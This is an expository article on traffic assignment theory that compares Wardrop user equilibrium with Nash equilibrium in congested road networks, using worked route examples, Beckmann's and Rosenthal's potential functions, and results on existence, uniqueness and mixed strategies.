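# Wardrop user equilibrium and Nash equilibrium in congested traffic networks

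## Two definitions of a stable traffic pattern

Wardrop equilibrium and Nash equilibrium are two definitions of a stable traffic pattern on a congested road network. In both, nobody who chooses routes can save time by switching while everyone else's choices stay the same. They differ in how they treat the delay that a driver adds to a road by joining it. In a Wardrop equilibrium, which transport planners also call a user equilibrium, each driver is treated as too small a part of the traffic to affect any travel time. In a Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players, each player takes into account the delay that its own switch would cause. That delay may be a fraction of a second for one car among thousands, but it can be considerable for a company that routes several hundred vehicles.

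Planners have long used Wardrop's concept to predict which roads commuters will take, which helps them decide where to add capacity and how high to set tolls (Correa and Stier-Moses, *Wardrop Equilibria*, 2010). Nash's concept comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Links, routes and travel times

A model of a road network consists of road segments, called links, and the points where they meet. A route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. An origin-destination pair is a starting point and an end point between which a given amount of traffic must travel, for example 2,000 cars an hour from a suburb to a city centre. The flow on a link or a route is the amount of traffic on it, usually measured in vehicles per hour.

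Drivers choose routes, but they meet congestion on links. A link can belong to many routes, so two drivers who share neither an origin nor a destination can still slow each other down. The flow on a link is the sum of the flows on all the routes that include it, and the travel time of a route is the sum of the times on its links. Practical networks can have more than ten thousand links, a million origin-destination pairs and a billion routes in use, according to *Network Models of Route Choice*, an explainer from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications.

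Each link has a cost function c(x), which gives the travel time at flow x and never falls as x rises. Planners often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads. In its usual form, it multiplies the travel time on an empty link by 1 + 0.15(x/Q)⁴, where Q is the link's capacity. A link at capacity then takes 15% longer than an empty one, and a link at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long as an empty one. The basic model greatly simplifies traffic by assuming that the amount of traffic is fixed, that every driver knows all the travel times in advance and cares only about time, and that the time on a link depends only on that link's flow.

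Suppose 2,000 cars must get from a suburb to the centre during one rush hour, and drivers can choose between two roads. A wide, roundabout road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it. A narrow, direct road takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it. If 600 cars take the narrow road, the trip takes them 16 minutes, so a driver on the wide road could save time by switching. If 1,400 take it, the trip takes 24 minutes, and a driver would save time by moving to the wide road. Travel times depend on which roads drivers choose, and those choices depend on travel times, so forecasters need a rule for which traffic pattern drivers will settle into.

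### Wardrop's two criteria

John Glen Wardrop, a British traffic researcher, proposed such a rule at a meeting of road engineers on 24 January 1952. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, Wardrop (1952) started from a problem with how engineers judged planned roads. They usually made a rather arbitrary assumption about speeds on the new road and then assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. But extra traffic slows a road, so the reassigned vehicles would change the speeds the forecast had assumed.

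Wardrop considered two criteria for dividing traffic among alternative routes. Under the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle that tried an unused route would take longer. Under the second, "the average journey time is a minimum". Later writers call these Wardrop's first and second principles, but the names "equal times" and "minimum average" are easier to tell apart.

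Wardrop thought equal journey times were quite likely in practice, because traffic might settle into a state in which "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". This was a plausible assumption rather than a finding, since nobody had yet surveyed a road network in enough detail to apply the theory. Wardrop also acknowledged that drivers care about comfort and the state of the road. With the two roads above, the times are equal, at 20 minutes, when 1,000 cars take each road.

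Wardrop's wording, read strictly, requires every unused route to be slower than the used ones, which is slightly too strong. Suppose only 1,000 cars want to travel. If they all take the narrow road, the trip takes 20 minutes, and the empty wide road would also take 20 minutes. No driver can gain by switching, but the pattern fails Wardrop's condition because the unused road is not slower. No other division of the 1,000 cars meets the condition either. Modern definitions require only that no unused route be faster. Correa and Stier-Moses, for example, define a flow as a Wardrop equilibrium if every route with traffic on it has the minimum travel time for its origin-destination pair.

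The minimum-average criterion defines the system optimum, the flow with the least total travel time. (For a fixed amount of traffic, minimizing the average also minimizes the total.) Wardrop found the condition for this optimum by imagining a tiny transfer of flow from one used route to another, which must leave the total unchanged at the optimum. On a road with flow x and travel time c(x), the total time is x·c(x), and one more unit of flow adds c(x) + x·c′(x). The first term is the added vehicle's own travel time, and the second is the slowdown c′(x) it causes, multiplied by the x vehicles it delays. At the system optimum, this sum is equal on all used routes.

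On the narrow road the sum is 10 + x/100 + x/100, which equals the wide road's 20 minutes when x = 500. The system optimum therefore sends 500 cars down the narrow road in 15 minutes and 1,500 down the wide road in 20. The total is 37,500 vehicle-minutes, compared with 40,000 when the two roads take equal time. Drivers choosing their own routes would not keep to this pattern, since anyone on the wide road could save about five minutes by switching. Maintaining it would take something like the central controller that Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) describe in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*. The gain can also be small, as in Wardrop's own three-route example, where the minimum-average rule improved the average journey only a little.

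Economists had noticed the equal-times pattern a generation earlier. In 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described carts dividing themselves between two roads. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, analyzed the same case for trucks choosing between a broad, badly surfaced road and a narrow, good one. Trucks crowd onto the good road until "it becomes equally profitable to use the broader but poorer highway" (quoted in McDonald (2013), *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*). Knight also called this result an equilibrium. Each trucker considers the cost of the trip but ignores the congestion the truck imposes on others, which is the x·c′(x) term missing from the drivers' calculation above. Wardrop added a general statement for any number of routes and briefly suggested that both criteria could apply between any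 two points of a network. In 1956, Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten provided a method for whole networks by turning the equal-times condition into an optimization problem.

### Nash's definition

Two years before Wardrop's talk, the mathematician John Nash published a much more general definition of stability in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). He considered games with a finite number of players, each with a finite list of pure strategies, where every combination of choices gives each player a payoff. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means picking among the pure ones at random with fixed probabilities. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. A combination that counters itself is an equilibrium point, because every player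 is already making a best reply to everyone else. Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium point if players may use mixed strategies.

On a road network the strategies are routes, and each player wants the lowest travel time instead of the highest payoff. A traffic pattern is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a shorter travel time by switching routes while everyone else's route stays fixed, with travel times recalculated to include the switch. A driver on the wide road who considers the narrow one compares 20 minutes with 10 + (x + 1)/100 minutes, where x is the number of cars already on the narrow road. The "+ 1" is the driver's own car, which adds 0.6 seconds, and the Wardrop condition has no such term.

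### Who the players are

Nash's definition can apply to traffic only after someone has decided who the players are. Research on route choice has three standard models.

A nonatomic game has a continuum of players, none of whom affects travel times alone, so traffic can be divided as finely as a fluid. Wardrop's calculations treat traffic this way, even though he worded his criterion in terms of "a single vehicle". To decide whether an unused route would be slower, he used its travel time at zero additional flow, which assumes that a vehicle trying the route adds no congestion.

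An atomic unsplittable game has finitely many players, each of whom sends all their traffic along one route. An "atom" is a lump of traffic with a size of its own. The obvious example is a driver with one car. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) also allows players of different weights, so a player might be a motorcycle, a lorry or a convoy that has to stay together.

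An atomic splittable game also has finitely many players, but each may divide its traffic among several routes. This is the natural model of a fleet of delivery vans or driverless taxis. A player's strategy is a list of flows, giving the number of its vehicles on each link. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2026) still uses Nash's equilibrium condition, that no player can lower its own cost by choosing another list while the others keep theirs. Players need not be companies, since *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983) associates each player with an origin-destination pair, as if one dispatcher controlled all the traffic between two towns.

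These models allow a short proof of how the two equilibria are related. If one player in the nonatomic game moves from route P to route R, all flows and travel times stay the same, because a single player's share of the traffic is zero. The player's travel time on R would therefore be the current travel time on R. Nash's condition is that no player can shorten their trip by switching routes, so P must be no slower than R at the present flow. Since this holds for every player and every alternative route, all used routes take the minimum time, which is the Wardrop condition. Conversely, if all used routes take the minimum time, no player can shorten their trip by switching. A Wardrop equilibrium is thus the Nash equilibrium of the game with a continuum of players, once Nash's definition is extended beyond the finite games of the 1950 paper. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper were the first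 to notice a connection, in work from 1958 onwards.

A "Wardrop forecast" and a "Nash forecast" use the same theory of behavior, in which players look after themselves and respond to travel times. They differ in which game they use to describe the road.

### When a "Nash flow" is a Wardrop flow

Because of this equivalence, many authors use Nash's name for Wardrop's concept, especially in computer science. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) used it this way in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, define a Nash equilibrium for infinitesimal drivers, which they say is "also called a Nash flow or Wardrop equilibrium". The "Nash flow" in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity in Flows* (2026) also consists of infinitely many particles. Others use the two names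 for different concepts. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010), for example, compare the total delay of an "atomic Nash equilibrium", whose players can split their flow, with that of a Wardrop equilibrium. Transport researchers also use other terms. Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow introduced "user-optimized" and "system-optimizing" in 1969 for Wardrop's two criteria, and "traffic assignment" often means the equal-times solution.

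The words "nonatomic", "infinitesimal" and "continuum" indicate a Wardrop flow, while "n players", "weights" and "atomic" indicate a finite game. If the vocabulary is unclear, the inequality that defines equilibrium distinguishes the two. Cheng and Jiang compare the travel times of two routes under the same flow, so the player's move does not change the flow. In *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, Sakos (2025) defines the atomic case by comparing a player's present travel time with the time after that player has moved, when any link the player has newly joined carries x + 1 units instead of x.

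Results for one game can fail in another. For example, all Wardrop equilibria of a network have the same total travel time if the cost functions are continuous and never fall as flow rises, but two equilibria of an atomic unsplittable game on the same network can have different totals.

### Where the predictions part

Two features of a finite game can make its equilibrium differ from Wardrop's. One is that a player takes into account its own effect on travel time. Return to the equal-times pattern, with 1,000 cars on each road, and suppose that one company controls 500 of the cars on the narrow road. If it moves one of them to the wide road, that car still needs 20 minutes, but the company's other 499 cars each get through 0.01 minutes sooner, which saves about five minutes in all. The company gains by moving the car, so the Wardrop flow is not a Nash equilibrium. The 500 cars on the narrow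 road that belong to other people save about as much time, but the company has no reason to count that saving, so its choices generally fall short of the system optimum. A driver with only one car has no other cars to speed up and gains nothing by moving.

The other feature is that traffic may come in indivisible units. Suppose the 2,000 cars travel as five convoys of 400, each of which must stay on one road. No arrangement puts exactly 1,000 cars on the narrow road. With two convoys on it, the narrow road takes 18 minutes and the wide road takes 20. No convoy on the wide road gains by switching, because a third convoy would raise the narrow road's time to 22 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium in which two used routes take different times, which Wardrop's criterion forbids.

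Fleets that can divide their traffic freely differ from the Wardrop model only in accounting for their own effect on congestion. Players who must stay on one route also differ in that their traffic is indivisible. This second difference is small when each player is a single car. If an odd number of drivers choose between two identical roads, a pure equilibrium, in which nobody picks at random, leaves one road with one more car than the other. Players can also use mixed strategies, which make the flows random, unlike those in Wardrop's model. Cominetti and colleagues point out that if each of those drivers chooses a road by tossing a coin, that is also a Nash equilibrium, and the number of cars on each road is then random.

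## How a Wardrop equilibrium is derived

### Two routes

Suppose 3,000 vehicles an hour must travel from a suburb to a city centre. Route 1 takes 10 + x₁/100 minutes when x₁ vehicles an hour use it, and route 2 takes 15 + x₂/200 minutes when x₂ use it. Route 1 is quicker when empty, but every hundred extra vehicles an hour add a minute to route 1 and only half a minute to route 2.

If everyone took route 1, the trip would last 40 minutes while route 2 stood empty at 15. If everyone took route 2, the trip would last 30 minutes while route 1 stood empty at 10. Both routes must therefore carry traffic at equilibrium, and Wardrop's condition makes their times equal:

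10 + x₁/100 = 15 + x₂/200, with x₁ + x₂ = 3,000.

Substituting 3,000 − x₁ for x₂ gives 3x₁ = 4,000. Route 1 therefore carries 1,333⅓ vehicles an hour, route 2 carries 1,666⅔, and both routes take 23⅓ minutes. Total travel time is 3,000 × 23⅓, or 70,000 vehicle-minutes for each hour's traffic. The flows can be fractional because they are rates, and 1,333⅓ vehicles an hour is the same as 4,000 vehicles every three hours.

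This calculation applies only when both routes carry traffic. With only 400 vehicles an hour, the same equations would put −67 vehicles on route 2, which means that route 2 should be empty. All 400 vehicles take route 1 in 14 minutes, and no driver switches because route 2 would take 15. Drivers start using route 2 only when demand passes 500 vehicles an hour. With more routes, most of the work is finding out which of them carry traffic.

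### Several parallel routes

Wardrop solved this problem for any number of routes that share no links. Measurements on London streets and American highways suggested that speed falls roughly linearly as flow rises. Since travel time is distance divided by speed, he gave route i the nonlinear travel time bᵢ/(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where qᵢ is the flow that joins the route, bᵢ is the travel time before any of it joins, and pᵢ is the flow at which speed would drop to zero.

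The first step is to number the routes in order of bᵢ, the quickest first. Suppose the common travel time t lies between b₃ and b₄. Route 4 and all later routes must then be empty, because even without the new traffic they take longer than t. Routes 1 to 3 must all carry traffic, because drivers would switch to an empty one, which would take less time than t. Solving the travel time formula for flow gives qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − bᵢ/t) on each route in use. Adding up these flows gives the total traffic Q for each value of t. Since Q rises with t, only one value of t matches the traffic that has to travel.

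The same method works when travel times are straight lines, as in the running example. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, give the solution as a formula. Let bᵢ be a route's empty-road time and λᵢ the number of vehicles that add one minute to it, so that λ is 100 for route 1 and 200 for route 2. A new route comes into use when there is enough traffic to slow every quicker route to the new route's empty-road time. For route j, that amount is the sum of (bⱼ − bᵢ)λᵢ over the quicker routes. Once the routes in use are known, the common time is

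t = (Q + sum of bᵢλᵢ) / (sum of λᵢ).

For the two routes this gives (3,000 + 1,000 + 3,000)/300, which is 23.33 minutes again. Suppose a third route is added that takes 20 + x₃/100 minutes. Drivers start to use it when total demand exceeds 10 × 100 + 5 × 200 = 2,000 vehicles an hour, so it carries some of the 3,000. The common time falls to 9,000/400 = 22.5 minutes, with 1,250, 1,500 and 250 vehicles an hour on the three routes. If the third route took 25 minutes when empty, drivers would use it only when demand exceeded 3,500 vehicles an hour, and the two-route solution would not change.

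### Beckmann's problem

On a real network, routes share links, so one stream of traffic can affect another's choice of route. Cominetti (2020), in *Non-Atomic Routing Games*, gives an example with two streams of traffic, each of one unit. Both can use a central link whose travel time equals its flow. The first stream can avoid it by a route that takes 2, and the second by a route that takes 1.8. At equilibrium, all of the first stream and 0.8 of the second use the central link, so its travel time is 1.8. Without the first stream, all of the second would use the central link. In a city with thousands of such streams, ranking routes by their empty-road times no longer shows which ones carry traffic.

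The solution came from a project that the RAND Corporation funded at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten issued the work as a RAND memorandum, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), and Yale University Press published it as a book the next year. *In Memoriam*, by Boyce and Nagurney, quotes the book's principle that "traffic follows shortest routes in terms of average cost". Average cost here is what each driver experiences, excluding the delay the driver causes to others.

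Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, assumed that each road user takes traffic conditions as given, "unaffected by his own particular choice". They noted that large trucking firms near their terminals and the armed forces do not fit this assumption, because their traffic is heavy enough to change conditions noticeably. They regarded such users as "deviations from the norm" that would need a different model.

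The equilibrium can be found by solving Beckmann's problem, which is to minimize a quantity B over all flows that carry the required traffic. For each link, the integral of its cost function c(z) from z = 0 to the link's flow gives the area under the cost curve up to that flow. B is the sum of these areas over all links.

To see why the minimum is a Wardrop equilibrium, take a route P that carries traffic and any other route R between the same two places. Move a small amount of flow, ε, from P to R. Links that belong to both routes keep the same flow. Each link that is only on R gains ε, which adds a thin strip to the area under its cost curve. The strip is ε wide and c high, so B rises by about ε times the link's present travel time. Each link that is only on P loses a similar strip. Altogether, B changes by about

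ε × (travel time of R − travel time of P).

At the minimum, moving flow from P to R cannot lower B, so R must take at least as long as P. This holds for every route P that carries traffic and every alternative R. If R also carries traffic, the same argument with the routes swapped shows that P takes at least as long as R, so their times are equal. If R is empty, flow can only move onto it, so the argument shows only that R is no faster than P. These are Wardrop's conditions.

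Conversely, every Wardrop equilibrium is a minimum of B. Travel times never fall as flow rises, so B is convex, shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. If no small move lowers B, no large one does either. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, credits the three with the first rigorous formulation of Wardrop's equal-times criterion. They used the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, then a recent tool for minimizing a function under constraints.

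In the running example,

B = 10x₁ + x₁²/200 + 15x₂ + x₂²/400.

Moving traffic from route 2 to route 1 changes B at the rate (10 + x₁/100) − (15 + x₂/200), the difference between the two travel times. The rate is zero when the times are equal, at x₁ = 1,333⅓. B is then about 54,167 vehicle-minutes, less than the 70,000 that drivers spend in total. B is the total that would result if vehicles joined each link one after another and each vehicle's travel time were fixed when it joined. It leaves out the delay that later vehicles cause to earlier ones, so the flow that minimizes B generally does not minimize total travel time. Cominetti describes B as the continuous counterpart of a potential function that Robert Rosenthal found for games with finitely many players.

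Beckmann's problem can be very large. Cominetti counts about 220 million variables for a model of Santiago with 7,636 links and 29,000 origin-destination pairs. But the problem is a single convex minimization, and good algorithms exist for these.

Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*, check a solution link by link, without listing every route. They label each junction with the shortest travel time from a given origin. The label at the end of a link can exceed the label at its start by at most the link's travel time. The flow is an equilibrium if, for every origin, this difference equals the travel time on each link that traffic from that origin uses.

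### Existence and uniqueness

If the cost functions are continuous, B is continuous too. The possible flows form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches a minimum on such a set. A Wardrop equilibrium therefore exists.

Whether there is only one takes a little more work. Suppose x is an equilibrium, and freeze all travel times at their equilibrium values. Everyone is already on a shortest route, so no other way of routing the traffic could have a lower total at these frozen times. For any other possible flow y,

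sum over links of c(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0.

If y is an equilibrium as well, the same inequality holds with x and y swapped. Adding the two gives

sum over links of [c(x) − c(y)]·(y − x) ≥ 0.

But no term in this sum can be positive. On a link where y is larger than x, c(y) is at least as large as c(x), so the term is zero or negative. The term is also zero or negative where y is smaller. Every term must therefore be zero, so each link has the same travel time in both equilibria. If travel times strictly rise with flow, each link also has the same flow.

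If travel times do not strictly increase with traffic, more than one set of flows can be an equilibrium. For example, if two alternative roads both take 20 minutes however many cars use them, any split of the traffic between them is an equilibrium. A forecaster can then predict the travel time but not the number of cars on each road.

Route flows may be undetermined even when link flows are unique. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour drive from a suburb to a bridge by one of two identical roads, north or south, and then from the bridge to the centre by one of two identical streets, east or west. If times rise with flow, each road and each street carries 500 cars an hour at equilibrium. The 500 cars from the north road can split between the two streets in any proportion, as long as the cars from the south road bring the total on each street to 500. Every such split is an equilibrium with the same travel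 times. Wardrop's conditions therefore determine how many cars use each street, but not how many turn from the north road into the east street, which an engineer might need to know when designing the junction.

These results assume that a link's travel time never falls as its flow rises and that all drivers have the same cost on a link. Without the first assumption, the flow that minimizes B would still be an equilibrium, but Correa and Stier-Moses note that B might have several local minima and the link flows might not be unique. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, points out that equilibrium flows also need not be unique when drivers differ, for instance because congestion affects some of them more than others.

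Even when the equilibrium is unique, more traffic between one pair of places can reduce the flow on some link, as in examples by Dietrich Braess and Caroline Fisk that Klimm and Warode cite. A planner who wants to know how busy a link can become therefore cannot simply calculate the equilibrium for the highest demand.

### When traffic on one link delays another

So far, the travel time on each link has depended only on that link's own flow. That assumption fails at junctions where one stream gives way to another, on two-way roads where oncoming traffic prevents overtaking, and wherever lorries and cars slow each other to different degrees.

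Suppose traffic on route 2 must give way to traffic from route 1 at a junction near the centre. Route 1 still takes 10 + x₁/100 minutes, but route 2 now takes 15 + x₂/200 + x₁/150. Setting the times equal gives 2,400 vehicles on route 1 and 600 on route 2, and both routes take 34 minutes.

Beckmann's method needs a function whose slope with respect to x₁ is the time on route 1 and whose slope with respect to x₂ is the time on route 2. A smooth function with these slopes exists only if an extra vehicle on route 1 slows route 2 exactly as much as an extra vehicle on route 2 slows route 1. Stella Dafermos showed in the early 1970s that a convex minimization still gives the equilibrium in this symmetric case. At the give-way junction, traffic on route 1 slows route 2 but traffic on route 2 does not slow route 1, so no such function exists. This problem is easy to avoid with only two routes and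 a fixed total, because x₁ alone determines everything, but it generally can't be avoided this way in a larger network.

The inequality with frozen travel times still holds at equilibrium, because it doesn't use B. If c(x) is now a link's travel time given the flows on all links, a flow x is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if the sum of c(x)·(y − x) over all links is at least zero for every possible flow y. M. J. Smith published this condition in 1979. The next year, Dafermos recognized it as a variational inequality, a type of problem that mathematicians had already studied in other fields. According to Nagurney, this made it possible to analyze and calculate equilibria for networks with asymmetric effects.

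The variational inequality always has a solution if travel times are continuous. The solution is unique if, for any two different flows x and y, the sum of [c(x) − c(y)]·(x − y) is positive. Roughly, this requires the traffic on each link to affect that link's travel time more strongly than traffic elsewhere does. The give-way example meets this condition, so its equilibrium is unique.

### When equal times and "no driver gains" differ

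The condition that all used routes have equal travel times matches the condition that no driver can gain by switching routes when each driver has zero size, but the two can differ when a driver or group of drivers has any positive size, however small.

They differ at the give-way junction. Both routes take 34 minutes, but suppose 60 vehicles move from route 1 to route 2. Their joining route 2 adds 0.3 minutes to its travel time, but their leaving route 1 takes away 0.4 minutes, because route 1's traffic delays route 2. Route 2 now takes 33.9 minutes, so the 60 drivers each save 0.1 minutes by switching, even though the two routes had equal times. Smaller groups also gain, but by less.

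No other flow satisfies the stricter condition that no small group can gain, either. Route 1 is faster if it carries fewer than 2,400 vehicles, and route 2 is faster if route 1 carries more. In both cases, a small enough group gains by moving to the faster route. Smith (1984), in *Two alternative definitions of traffic equilibrium*, proved that under reasonable conditions, when traffic streams interact at junctions, a Wardrop equilibrium exists but a "user-optimised" flow, which rules out gains by groups, may not. Heydecker (1986), in *On the definition of traffic equilibrium*, compared these two definitions with a new one. He established conditions on the cost function under which Wardrop's definition is equivalent to each of the others, and described a case in which all three differ.

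Sudden jumps in cost cause the opposite problem, where no division of traffic gives the routes equal costs, but there is one in which no driver wants to switch routes. A jump can represent a toll that rises in steps, a strict limit on capacity, or a change from free-flowing to congested traffic. In a variant of the original two-route example, every driver on route 1 must pay a toll when the route's flow exceeds 1,200 vehicles an hour. Drivers dislike the toll as much as four extra minutes of travel.

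When route 1 carries 1,200 vehicles or fewer, its cost is at most 22 minutes and route 2's is at least 24. When it carries more, its cost is over 26 minutes including the toll, and route 2's is less than 24. The costs are never equal, so there is no Wardrop equilibrium. But with exactly 1,200 vehicles on route 1, nobody wants to switch, because drivers on route 1 already have the faster trip and a driver who switched from route 2 would trigger the toll and face a cost of 26 minutes instead of 24. Nobody pays the toll, and total travel time is 69,600 vehicle-minutes, slightly less than the 70,000 without the toll.

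Bernstein and Smith (a different Smith), in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs* (1994), proposed a definition that covers such cases. In their "user equilibrium", a driver compares the current cost of a route with what another route would cost just after a tiny amount of traffic moved to it. When costs are continuous, this is the same as Wardrop's definition. Dafermos had earlier required that no sufficiently small group gain by switching. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that this requirement is stronger because it describes commuters who switch together, while the Bernstein–Smith definition describes an individual commuter. The give-way example meets the Bernstein–Smith requirement but not Dafermos's, because small groups still gain by switching, though the gain approaches zero as the group gets smaller.

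Even the weaker kind of equilibrium may not exist, depending on what happens exactly at the jump. Suppose the toll applies at 1,200 vehicles or more, instead of only above 1,200. At exactly 1,200, route 1 now counts as 26 minutes with the toll included, so its drivers want to leave. At any lower flow, drivers on route 2 want to switch to route 1, so no flow is stable.

Bernstein and Smith therefore required costs to be lower semicontinuous, meaning here that the lower cost applies at a jump. They proved that a user equilibrium then exists under fairly general conditions, and used the result to design step tolls under which traffic has a stable pattern. Correa and Stier-Moses write that Wardrop equilibria exist when costs are lower semicontinuous. This can hold only for a relaxed definition of equilibrium like this one, because the original toll satisfies the condition but has no flow with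 equal costs.

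## Nash equilibrium when every driver is a player

### Counting one's own car

Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles in the running example has its own driver, and all of them travel in the same hour. Each driver counts their own car, so a driver considering a switch to a road with k cars expects the trip to take c(k + 1) minutes instead of c(k).

Drivers are slightly less inclined to switch routes under this test than under Wardrop's, because c(k + 1) is never smaller than c(k). A Wardrop equilibrium with a whole number of cars on every route is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium need not be a Wardrop equilibrium, because two used routes can take different times as long as the gap is no larger than the delay that one more car would add to the faster route.

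Let k be the number of cars on route 1, which takes 10 + k/100 minutes. Route 2 then has 3,000 − k cars and takes 15 + (3,000 − k)/200 minutes. A driver on route 1 has no reason to leave if

10 + k/100 ≤ 15 + (3,000 − k + 1)/200,

which means that k is at most 1,333⅔. A driver on route 2 has no reason to leave if

15 + (3,000 − k)/200 ≤ 10 + (k + 1)/100,

which means that k is at least 1,332⅔. The only whole number between these limits is 1,333, a third of a vehicle less than Wardrop's answer. Route 1 takes 23.33 minutes and route 2 takes 23.335, so the 1,667 drivers on route 2 have the longer trip by 0.3 seconds. None of them can do anything about it, since a driver who moved would be the 1,334th car on route 1 and would need 23.34 minutes.

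The equilibrium determines how many drivers take each route but not which drivers. Any 1,333 of the 3,000 could be on route 1, so the game has an enormous number of pure equilibria that look identical in traffic counts.

### Rosenthal's sum

In *The network equilibrium problem in integers*, Rosenthal (1973) found a counterpart to Beckmann's problem for networks with a whole number of drivers. Let R be the sum over all links of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k), where k is the number of cars on the link.

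Beckmann's B uses the area under each link's cost curve from zero to the present flow. R replaces that area with a row of bars, one for each car, each one unit wide and as high as the curve at the bar's right-hand edge. Sagnol and Borndörfer (2013), in *Lecture #6 Notes*, describe the sum as a "discrete integral". In the running example,

R = 10x₁ + x₁(x₁ + 1)/200 + 15x₂ + x₂(x₂ + 1)/400.

At the equilibrium R is about 54,178 vehicle-minutes, only 11 more than B.

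To see what R is good for, let one driver switch from route P to route Q. On links that belong to both routes nothing changes. Each link that is only on Q gains a car, so its sum gains the term c(k + 1), which is exactly the time the driver will now spend there. Each link that is only on P loses the last term of its sum, c(k), which is exactly the time the driver used to spend there. Altogether, R changes by

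(the driver's new travel time) − (the driver's old travel time).

The statement for R is exact and applies to a whole car, whereas the corresponding statement for Beckmann's B was approximate and applied to a small amount of flow.

A pure equilibrium exists because finitely many drivers and routes allow only finitely many arrangements, so some arrangement has the lowest R. If a driver in that arrangement could save time by switching routes, the switch would lower R by the amount saved. No arrangement has a lower R, so no driver can save time. Nash's 1950 theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every finite game only if players may choose at random, and Rosenthal's proof shows that drivers with equal-sized cars don't need to randomize. The proof requires all drivers to have the same travel time on a link, but, as Rosenthal pointed out, it does not require travel times to rise with traffic.

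The same property of R shows how drivers could reach an equilibrium without anyone calculating it. Suppose all 3,000 drivers start on route 1 and switch one at a time, each only when it saves them time. Every switch lowers R, so no arrangement can recur and the switching must stop. Here it stops after 1,667 switches. On a large network the switching might take far longer, which matters for computing equilibria.

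The argument depends on drivers switching roads one at a time. If all 3,000 drivers moved to the empty road on the same day, they would leave their original road empty, and if they all reacted again, they would move back to it.

Solving Beckmann's problem and rounding the answer to whole cars, instead of solving R, works in the running example but fails badly in a case Rosenthal constructed. Six drivers leave the same place for six different destinations. Each can take a direct road of their own, which takes 40x² minutes at flow x, or a route through a shared road, which takes 7 + x minutes. If traffic were divisible, half of each car would take the direct road, in 40 × ¼ = 10 minutes, and the other six halves would put three cars' worth of traffic on the shared road, also taking 10 minutes. But a whole car takes 40 minutes on the direct road and at most 13 on the shared one, so all six drivers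 take the shared road, which carries twice as much traffic as in the continuous solution.

The two cases differ in how much one more car adds to the travel time on a link. In the running example, it adds 0.6 seconds to route 1 and 0.3 seconds to route 2. In Rosenthal's example, it raises the direct road's travel time from zero to 40 minutes. That road is artificial, but the example shows that the total number of drivers is the wrong thing to look at if some links carry only a handful of them.

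### Drivers who choose at random

The pure equilibrium requires 1,333 particular drivers to take route 1 and the other 1,667 to take route 2, although nothing distinguishes one driver from another. If all drivers follow the same rule and cannot coordinate, the rule must involve chance. Suppose each driver independently takes route 1 with probability p.

A driver who takes route 1 expects to meet 2,999p other cars there, and one who takes route 2 expects to meet 2,999(1 − p). Drivers are willing to choose at random only if both routes have the same expected time:

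10 + (1 + 2,999p)/100 = 15 + (1 + 2,999(1 − p))/200.

This gives p = 3,998/8,997, or about 0.444. The number of cars on route 1 is now random, with a mean of 3,000p, or about 1,333, which is again almost exactly Wardrop's answer. But the standard deviation is √(3,000 × 0.444 × 0.556), or about 27 cars.

Those 27 vehicles are about 80 times the third of a vehicle lost to rounding. Route 1 carries between 1,306 and 1,360 cars on about two days in three, and exactly 1,333 on only about one day in 70. With 27 cars too many, it takes about 24 seconds longer than route 2, whereas rounding alone changes its time by 0.2 seconds. On most days, one group of drivers will therefore find that the other road would have been quicker. This is still an equilibrium because nobody can know beforehand which road that will be.

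Randomness has little effect on the average travel time. Each driver expects to spend 23.337 minutes on the road, about 0.2 seconds more than in Wardrop's solution. A planner who needs only the average can therefore ignore the randomness, but neither the Wardrop flow nor the pure equilibrium shows how much travel times vary from day to day.

Many other equilibria lie between these two cases, with some drivers always taking the same road and the rest choosing at random. Cominetti and colleagues describe them for two identical roads, and they also exist in the running example. Suppose 1,300 drivers always take route 1, 1,600 always take route 2, and the remaining 100 take route 1 with probability 0.33. Again no driver can lower their expected time, but the standard deviation of the number of cars on route 1 is about five. Nash's definition therefore determines the average number of cars on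 route 1 to within one vehicle, but allows a day-to-day standard deviation anywhere from zero to about 27.

In a mixed equilibrium, drivers may choose their routes at random, which few commuters do. Harks and Klimm (2012), in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, consider mixed equilibria "often unrealistic in practice". Traffic can also vary because different people travel on different days. Cominetti and colleagues also study a game in which each driver takes part only with some probability and chooses a route before knowing who else will be on the road. This game always has a pure equilibrium.

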